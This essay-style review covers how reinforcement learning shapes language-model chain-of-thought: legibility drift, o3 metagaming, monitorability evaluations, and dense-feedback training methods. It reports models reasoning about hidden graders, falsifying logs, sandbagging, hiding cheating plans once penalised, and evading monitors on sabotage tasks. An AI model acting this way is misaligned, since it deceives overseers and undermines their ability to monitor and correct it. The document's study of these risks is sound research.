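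The truncation test is weak evidence that the strange words themselves mattered. It removed everything after the first bad chunk, including any sensible reasoning, and forced the model to answer from an unfamiliar kind of text. A commenter proposed deleting only the nonsensical words, then training the model on the cleaned text so it could get used to the gap, and predicted a loss of less than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for models as illegible as OpenAI's o3, but had not run the test.

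A larger problem emerged when a blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The blogger used the same code and the same 100 questions, with three samples each, but sent the requests to a different company's servers:

| | Original server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses that scored 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
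| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions that had produced the worst text, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on the original server and 48% of the time on the second. Both servers apparently ran the model at the same numerical precision, so the original was probably misconfigured. Jose agreed that faulty servers had contaminated the results and that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. He thought the QwQ results were probably less affected, but he was not confident.

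Legibility is also hard to measure. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports failed attempts to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models. It also found that different language-model judges gave inconsistent scores and that some may penalise Chinese words that make sense in context. When the author gave QwQ complete chains of thought to continue from, the less legible ones led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) treats legibility as a relation between models of different strength, such as a model and its weaker monitor, which may be more relevant to oversight.

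Little of Jose's evidence is therefore relevant to what training did to R1. QwQ's responses with more strange text were no more accurate, so that text, if it is real, fits undirected drift better than rewriting.

### Which training settings make text drift

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes an attempt to produce illegible reasoning in small models. The researchers started from two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained LoRA adapters on mathematics problems with GRPO. Another language model rated the readability of the output from 0 to 100.

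High sampling temperature caused the strongest drift. At temperature $T$, a model picks each token with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the token's probability at temperature 1. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than the best one at temperature 1 is only 100 times less likely at temperature 1.5. Rollouts then contain many unlikely tokens, and when such a rollout succeeds, the update reinforces those tokens along with the reasoning.

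In several GSM8K runs with a temperature of 1.5 and a small entropy bonus, strange words became more frequent while accuracy rose or held steady. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus left few or none. On a larger set of about 64,000 problems, the high temperature produced strange words even without the bonus, and the trained model still used some of them when sampled at a temperature of 1.

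The reasoning between the strange words stayed readable and was enough to reach the answer, so the model seemed to have learned to ignore the gibberish. The same words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce the same words each time, so the shared starting model probably makes some kinds of junk more likely than others. So a habit's recurrence across runs does not prove that it is useful.

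The team also limited the length of the reasoning, hoping the model would compress it into an efficient private code, but found no example of this. When limits were too tight, the model mostly stopped reasoning and guessed. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the KL penalty, which rewarded the model for diverging from its reference model. The model often solved the problem in ordinary English and then added hundreds of punctuation marks, which raised the divergence without affecting the answer. At a low temperature of 0.3, even models trained this way often stayed legible.

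Forcing a model to write too much may have a similar effect. In an informal report, someone training a four-billion-parameter model to forecast prediction markets noticed its chains of thought getting shorter and added a penalty for missing a target length. The model wrote normal text with a loose target of around 600 tokens, strange text with a tighter one of around 1,000, and gibberish with a target near the original length of 1,600. The logs no longer exist, so nobody can check these results.

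The settings in these experiments changed how the text looked but not how the model solved problems, as expected from undirected drift. But the models were small and the runs were short. Once a model regularly writes meaningless tokens, longer training might lead it to use them to solve problems, since using them occasionally would earn at least as much reward as never using them. Deleting the tokens at several stages of a long run, and briefly retraining the model on the cleaned text each time, would show when removing them began to reduce accuracy.

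### Is drift away from readable English the default?

The strangest published chains of thought come from o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. In its reasoning on GPQA questions, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, and some passages repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" with no obvious meaning. In 2026, researchers on an online forum debated whether outcome-only training leads to text like this unless developers prevent it.

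Those who expect the language of reasoning text to drift say that an outcome reward gives a model no reason to use words in their usual sense. They compare this to the way people's private notes become unreadable to others and languages change when their speakers live apart. They point out that R1-Zero's text became hard to read and that DeepSeek-AI had to take steps to correct this in R1. They also cite checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training, in which ordinary words gradually acquired new meanings, though they do not claim that models invent a new language. One of them, who had studied these checkpoints, now attributes most of the repetitive gibberish in the released o3 to later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought.

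Their critics regard o3 as the exception. They list Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models that write something close to ordinary English, even though some are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. They think legibility depends on the text a model starts from and how well developers set up the training, and that repetitive loops are a fault that better training would remove. They also object that the other side can dismiss any legible model by suggesting that its developer did something to keep it legible, so no observation could count against drift.

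Another participant examined DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training included a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. In long chains of thought, the model drops verbs and spaces and shortens names. Some of these abbreviations save no tokens, although they could look like the start of a more efficient code. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and a 92-token passage shrank to 89 when the participant restored the full words. Occasional Chinese phrases contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type by sound. Both details suggest that the model was copying human shorthand from its pretraining data, which would make this reweighting even though the text looks new.

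Several confounds make comparisons between finished models hard to interpret. Developers may train a new model on an earlier model's chains of thought, so that it inherits a good or bad style before its own reinforcement learning begins, and they may filter those examples for legibility. Graders may also see the reasoning, deliberately or by accident. Participants in the dispute noted that Anthropic had trained on its models' reasoning until Claude 4.5, that later models still learned from earlier models' reasoning, and that graders accidentally saw the chain of thought in some recent training. Rewards for a polite, well-written final answer may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats such indirect pressure as a separate risk from drift caused by more reinforcement learning.

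R1-Zero avoids most of these confounds because it started from a pretrained model with no examples of long reasoning. The critics recall its text as much more legible than o3's. Jose's scores, which averaged 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1, aren't conclusive either. If they are sound, DeepSeek-AI's measures to make R1 readable achieved very little, but faulty servers may have spoiled them, in which case they provide no evidence of illegibility.

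It seems well established that some words drifted in meaning in o3's reasoning. It is unclear whether such drift happens by default, because outsiders know of very few large training runs in which nothing favoured readable text. Developers could settle much of this by publishing samples from regular checkpoints of such a run and a record of what the graders were given.

### Reasoning about tests and graders

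Changes in what o3 reasons about have been measured better than changes in its style. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on a period of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capability and came before any safety training. Over this period, in tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of rollouts in which it said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks were alignment tests.

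That is a tenfold increase, but it is a shift of only about 0.45 bits per rollout if we count only whether the remark appears. The model already made such remarks in one rollout out of fifty, so fewer than four doublings of the odds would produce the increase. It therefore fits reweighting, although the experiment doesn't show why the training tasks favoured the habit.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked more closely at the same run. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. In one example, a model given an impossible coding task reasons about whether hidden tests will catch its workaround. Metagaming increased in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks, but explicit remarks about being in an alignment test stayed at zero on the engineering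 tasks.

In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. When the researchers asked the model directly, it had not become significantly better at telling tests from real use. It seems to have become more inclined to use an ability it already had.

Incentives mattered too. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop its developers from deploying it. Over training, the model talked more about being in an evaluation in this version, but not in a version where a low score would stop deployment.

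The change in vocabulary was closer to rewriting. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in the run. Later it used them more often, and more often to mean some grader or overseer that the task had not mentioned. It also used "Redwood", from the name of an AI safety organisation, for various things related to evaluation and deception. These are familiar words in new roles, so a monitor that searches for words like "test" or "grader" would miss them. To know whether the usage is new, researchers would have to search a very large sample from before the run for the same words in the same senses. They would also need to replace the words with plain English and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

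The behaviour changed less consistently than the reasoning. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and must then send a copy of its answers to a safety board that can deny it upgrades. Its rate of misaligned actions in this test fluctuated with no significant net change. Across many of the alignment tests, the rate either rose or stayed about as high as before. Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly, succeeded very rarely in the training environments over the same period, so more talk about rewards is not by itself evidence of more cheating. The model did, however, begin to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

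Length experiments with small models suggest how quickly training can teach a model to satisfy the scoring rule instead of doing the task. A correct answer earned one point, and each token above or below a target length usually subtracted 0.002 points. After 8,000 problems, or roughly 60 updates, a model with a 10-token target on half of its problems wrote about 270 tokens on that half and still got 86.5% right. In a longer run with a 50-token target on every problem, the model had mostly stopped working out its answers after about 30,000 problems, or some 230 updates, and was adjusting its text to exactly 50 tokens instead.

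This did not increase the reward, since a correct answer of 270 tokens would have earned 0.56 points and a wrong one of exactly 50 tokens earned nothing. On long runs, even the training reward could fall. GRPO's normalisation is a likely reason. When all five rollouts for a problem are correct, they differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into full-sized advantages. A model that usually succeeds therefore gets a strong push on length from most groups, even at the expense of accuracy. Short guesses are easy for a base model to produce, so this change also looks like reweighting. Rerunning the experiment without the division would test the normalisation explanation.

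Later safety training changed o3's behaviour a great deal in some tests, though not always for the better:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. It fell much more in the log test, where the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or may have stopped writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. All the metagaming figures count only what appears in the chain of thought, so their usefulness depends on how much of the model's reasoning still appears there.

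### Whether monitors can still follow the reasoning

OpenAI tracks monitorability, which is how well a second model can predict facts about a model's behaviour from observable evidence such as the chain of thought. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing or unreadable. A fluent chain of thought that omits this information can therefore be less monitorable than one full of odd words.

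OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some of them, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether a monitor can detect from the chain of thought that the addition changed the model's behaviour. The score multiplies the share of cases with a change that the monitor catches by the share of cases without one that it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

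OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1. On average, it rose in the early steps and then changed little. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, so outcome training may help monitors when it lengthens reasoning, as it often does. But on GPQA questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI says larger runs could still reduce monitorability through shorter reasoning, indirect pressure or drift from noisy gradients. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, also warns that monitorability may be fragile under different training methods and continued scaling.

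A statistical error caused an apparent drop in the monitor's score late in training on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. Guan and colleagues later explained in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that they had sampled each problem 30 times with an incentive to underperform and 30 times without it, then kept every problem where the incentive seemed to have an effect. When the incentive has no real effect, about half of all problems still pass this filter by chance. The monitor then gets a low score for failing to find evidence of deliberate underperformance that did not happen.

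The corrected method uses some of the samples to choose problems and the rest to score them. After about step 600, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, too few for a reliable score. The drop is therefore no longer evidence of hidden reasoning, but the test also cannot confirm that monitorability did not fall after that point.

OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, which in practice means hiding them from the graders that set rewards. Its two runs are therefore a fair test of how reinforcement learning affects monitorability when developers try not to reward the reasoning itself. At that scale, reinforcement learning changed monitorability very little on average.

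The next large shift, in the opposite direction, came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

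The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The card also reports significantly lower scores at most output lengths, so shorter responses cannot fully explain the decrease.

It is hard to say how much of this drop outcome rewards caused. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers several times before writing each token, so more of the computation can happen without appearing in the text. OpenAI reportedly attributes little or none of the drop to this design, but outside commentators doubt that. Fortune also reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. OpenAI also changed its pretraining data and the grading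 used in reinforcement learning. If a model leaves incriminating details out of its reasoning, the omission could be a habit that training made more common, a side effect of those changes, or a new strategy.

Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate these causes, because the two models differ in too many ways. *Learning to Be Monitored* (October 2026) addresses a different question, but its design is better. It tests three smaller models before and after extra training meant to improve monitorability, using the same three monitors and twelve tasks throughout. Testing checkpoints from Astra's reinforcement learning in the same way would show whether monitorability was already low when the rewards began or fell during training. If it fell, training the same network without the loops would show how much the architecture contributed.

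## Whether denser feedback changes reasoning faster

If outcome training is slow because each rollout provides too few bits of feedback, then feedback with more bits per rollout should change a model's reasoning in fewer rollouts. Researchers have tried teacher models that score every token, written criticism, and scores for individual reasoning steps. Their results help separate Karpathy's two complaints, that the model gets very little feedback and that training spreads it crudely over the tokens.

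### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token that the student model writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives each token the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 6%, the advantage is $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3, so the update makes the token less likely. When the two models give a token the same probability, the advantage is zero. The average advantage over the student's own samples is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so training makes the student write more like the teacher.

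In one example, the answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began each wrong line of thought. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. An outcome reward would have penalised every token equally.

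The method saves a lot of computation. The developers of the Qwen3 models started from a student that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions, and then compared two ways of continuing:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with its own setup, raising a student model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimated that supervised training on more of a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, though this estimate relies on extrapolating a trend. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the replication as independent confirmation of Qwen's result. Zhu and colleagues trained very small adapters and got about 10% more training reward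 with distillation than with direct reinforcement learning over the same number of steps.

The lab's best-known figure, a 50- to 100-fold reduction in compute, comes from a different experiment. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model as the teacher and distilled it into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. The rest of the reduction came from shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

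This comparison is well controlled because both runs used the same network and ended with nearly the same behaviour. It shows that the change in reasoning could happen much faster than it had under reinforcement learning. But the comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the teacher, which in this case was the whole reinforcement learning run. Anyone who had to discover the skill first would have needed that run, plus a further 1–2% of its computation to copy the skill. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut once someone has found one.

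Denser feedback also speeds up training less than the number of scores would suggest. A teacher gives thousands of scores to a rollout of several thousand tokens, but the number of training steps fell only about 7- to 10-fold. Many of the scores probably add little, since a trained model and its base model usually give the highest probability to the same next token. In Gernitis's small experiment, models trained with a score for every token ended up less accurate than those trained with one score per rollout.

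Another experiment trained the student on a single mathematics problem. After 5,120 rollouts over 20 training steps, the student came close to the teacher's AIME performance. It could have learned little more than the problem's answer from right-or-wrong scores. The teacher's scores showed it how the teacher would continue from thousands of partial solutions, and those habits carried over to other problems.

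Dense scores can also help a model find rare combinations of habits. In the earlier example of four habits that each appear in one rollout per thousand, an outcome reward might not reinforce any of them until all four appear together. A teacher that already uses all four can reward each one the first time the student tries it. But the student still has to sample a habit before the teacher can score it, so a student with no chance of producing the right tokens needs another kind of training first. For example, the lab first trained a model on its internal documents to teach it their contents, then used distillation to restore the instruction-following that this training had damaged.

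Distillation can fail when the teacher reasons too differently from the student, or when the teacher scores higher on tests but has nothing new to teach. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues say in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is unclear when token-level scores help and when they do harm. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a later paper, calls the token-level estimate surprisingly brittle over long rollouts.

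### A model that teaches itself

A model can act as its own teacher if it gets to see feedback that it lacked while writing. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The model writes an answer, the environment returns feedback such as an error message, and the same model rereads its answer with the feedback in the prompt. Each token's advantage is

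$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the feedback. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers up to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." On rereading, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that included $n$, and leaves most of the rest alone.

On programming problems with error messages, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. This fits the bit argument, because an error message contains more information than a failing score.

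A second experiment is harder to explain by the number of bits in the feedback. The environment returned only a score, and under SDPO the model reread its failed attempts alongside one of its successful attempts at the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, which had access to the same scores and the same kind of rollouts. SDPO must therefore have made better use of the same feedback. The model already knew enough to spot where a failed attempt diverged from a good one, and rereading turned that knowledge into corrections for particular tokens.

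About two-thirds of SDPO's average lead after five hours of training came from one model on chemistry, where accuracy was 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO was still ahead in three of the ten combinations of model and subject.

Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to individual programming questions that the base model solved in fewer than 3% of sets of 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Unlike a failing score, an error message can help the model improve its next attempt before any attempt has succeeded. This weakens Patel's argument for tasks that return informative errors, although the pass rate on these questions, around one in 2,000, is still far from one in a trillion.

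In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model revises its answer after reading a critique and is then trained to give the revised answer without the critique. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that existing self-distillation methods do not guarantee that each update raises the reward, and that they can miss the delayed consequences of an early decision because they score tokens separately.

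### Written feedback

A numerical score can show that a step is bad, but very different mistakes may get the same score. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces such scores with written comments. It trains two models together, a generator that solves problems and a verifier that comments on each step. When all of the generator's attempts fail, the verifier finds the first mistake. The generator then restarts from that step and from every earlier one, with the comments in its prompt. The verifier earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the whole solution is right.

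The comments never become rewards. The generator learns from a restarted attempt only through the correctness of its final answer. The team tested parts of the method separately on MATH-500:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.6% |
| Restart at the first mistake, no comments | 74.8% |
| Restart at the first mistake, with comments | 78.5% |
| Restart from every step up to the mistake, no comments | 79.1% |
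| Restart from every step up to the mistake, with comments (STRIDE) | 84.6% |
| STRIDE with numerical step scores added | 82.6% |

Almost half of the 10-point gain appears without any comments. Restarting from a sound partial solution makes success more likely and concentrates the update on the steps that still need to improve. Comments add another 5.5 points. Extra computation does not explain the result, since GRPO reached at most 75.2% with the same 40 hours of training. The gain was much smaller for a Llama model, which scored 70.4% with STRIDE and 66.8% with GRPO.

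After training with STRIDE, 6.8% of redirected attempts succeeded on problems where the generator had failed every time. Zhang and colleagues describe these problems as otherwise unsolvable, but each group had only five rollouts. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the generator may already have been able to solve many of them.

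*GEPA* (2025) uses written feedback to improve a model's prompt without changing its weights. A language model reads complete rollouts, including tool calls and their results, describes what went wrong, and writes a better prompt. The method keeps the prompts that work best on different examples and combines their lessons. It learned much faster than GRPO, which used 24,000 rollouts, and finished with a higher score.

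If GRPO's scores were right-or-wrong, 24,000 of them could hold at most 3 kilobytes of information, the size of about 3,000 characters of plain text. A long prompt can hold as much, and a model that reads the rollouts can fill it with details that a score leaves out. GEPA therefore supports the claim that richer feedback speeds up improvement. But GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, so its results cannot show that richer feedback gives the weights new abilities.

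### Scores for individual steps

Process rewards were the first form of denser feedback for reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of model-written solutions, then trained a verifier on their judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over verifiers trained on final answers. The verifier chose among finished solutions, so this result does not show that step scores make reinforcement learning faster.

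Human labels were expensive, so researchers soon automated the labeling. One method completes a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the share of completions that are correct. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on such percentage scores. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains a verifier on final answers, then marks a step as the first error when the verifier's confidence drops sharply after it.

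Automatic step labels make feedback look denser than it is. Scoring 20 steps with 16 continuations each takes 320 additional rollouts, each providing at most one bit. The labels combine many outcome rewards into a more useful form without adding bits per rollout.

By 2026, numerical step scores had a mixed record in reinforcement learning. In the STRIDE experiments, TANGO, an earlier method that combines outcome rewards with step scores from a co-trained verifier, reached 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for GRPO. But adding step scores to STRIDE lowered its accuracy, probably because some of the scores were wrong. In Gernitis's runs, step scores did worse than outcome rewards. DeepSeek-AI had avoided learned graders in R1-Zero because models exploited them. Token-level scores from a teacher have been used more widely, including in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

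### A theorem about outcome and process supervision

Step scores may matter less than they seem to, because a learner can sometimes work them out from totals. Someone with many supermarket receipts that show only the items and the total can deduce each price, provided the items occur in enough different combinations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result of this kind. They fit a rule for scoring steps so that its scores add up to the observed total for each rollout, then use the rule in place of the missing step scores. The error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order

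$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of rollouts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate scoring rules, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

From this they conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to polynomial factors in $H$. The proof assumes a fixed set of independent rollouts from one policy, a total equal to the sum of the step scores, and a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. The data must also cover the situations the new policy will reach.

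A polynomial factor can be very large. To keep the error constant, $n$ must grow with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for 10 steps and a trillion for 10,000. This is an upper limit on what the method needs, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the factor. The theorem is also compatible with the bit argument, because right-or-wrong scores for every step supply at most $H$ times as many bits as a single outcome score, and a factor of $H$ is polynomial.

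Coverage is a more serious obstacle for language models. The receipt method works because the same item appears on many receipts. If each token is a step, the situation before it is all the text so far, which two long rollouts almost never share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of entire rollouts. If the new policy makes each token of a particular 10,000-token rollout 1% more likely than the old one did, the whole rollout becomes about $10^{43}$ times more likely, and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee would be more useful if a short summary, such as the equation that remains to be solved, could replace the full text.

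The theorem also doesn't cover online training, where the model keeps producing new data as it learns. Reasoning models learn this way, so the theorem doesn't predict how fast GRPO will work or rule out a large advantage for denser feedback.

Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step for the change in the model's chance of success preserves the best policy, whereas rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem. In a successful rollout, its chance is 20% after the first step, 30% after the second and 100% after the third. In a failed rollout, the chances are 80%, 80% and 0%. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, the rewards total 1.5 for the successful rollout and 1.6 for the failed one. If the reward is the change in that chance, the totals are +0.5 and −0.5. Some disappointing results with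 process rewards may therefore come from a poor choice of score.

### Supervised training on the model's own successes

Defenders of outcome rewards question whether the number of bits of feedback determines how fast a model learns. They say that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts with the pretraining loss works worse than policy gradients, even though that loss corrects every token. They suggest that predicting every token adds noise that obscures the useful signal.

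That explanation cannot be right for the first update. The gradient of the supervised loss on the successes is

$$-\sum_{y \text{ correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A step against this gradient is the same as a policy-gradient step with a raw reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both act on every token of the successful rollouts. Both also carry the same number of bits about the task, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which rollouts passed the filter. The comparison therefore does not show that dense information fails to help.

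One real difference is the use of failures. With raw rewards, training randomly pushes habits unrelated to success, and the variance of that push is proportional to the pass rate $p$. Subtracting the mean reward makes the variance proportional to $p(1-p)$. This reduces it tenfold at a pass rate of 90% but makes almost no difference at 10%. Failures can also widen the search. Chen and colleagues raised coverage by training only on groups in which every attempt had failed.

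The two methods also weight problems differently. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in seven of eight rollouts and a hard one in one of eight. Supervised training on the successes gets seven examples from the easy problem and one from the hard one. GRPO gives each success on the easy problem an advantage of 0.38 and the success on the hard one 2.65, so the total advantage given to successes is the same for both problems. Supervised training therefore favours problems the model already solves often, unless the developers limit the number of examples per problem.

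A third difference appears when training makes many updates on the same rollouts. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, which should on average have left the model unchanged, but it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab thinks this is probably because any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution. The first updates push the model towards those chance differences, and the remaining examples then no longer come from the current model.

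The size of each effect is unknown, and the defenders cite no measurements of the gap they describe. A useful experiment would start with supervised training on fresh successes after every update, then add equal weighting of problems, then add the failures. If the gap closed before the failures were added, they would matter less than fresh successes and equal weighting.

### What a score on the reasoning changes

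An outcome reward affects a model's reasoning only through the result, so a chain of thought that admits to a shortcut gets the same reward as one that conceals it if both lead to the same result. A reward on the reasoning steps depends on the text itself, so a model can get a higher reward by writing what the grader scores highly, whether or not the text reflects how it reached the answer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat could teach it to hide the plan and go on cheating.

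The methods for denser feedback differ in how much of this pressure they create. STRIDE shows the generator written comments but rewards only its final answers, so the generator gets no extra reward for reasoning that the verifier approves of. On-policy distillation pushes every token towards the teacher's way of writing. A student should therefore pick up a readable style from a readable teacher, but may also pick up a tendency to leave things out. SDPO pushes the model towards what it would have written with hindsight, which can be much shorter. In some comparisons, its responses were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's and more accurate. Shorter responses take less compute, but OpenAI's monitorability tests found that models were harder to monitor when they reasoned for less time.
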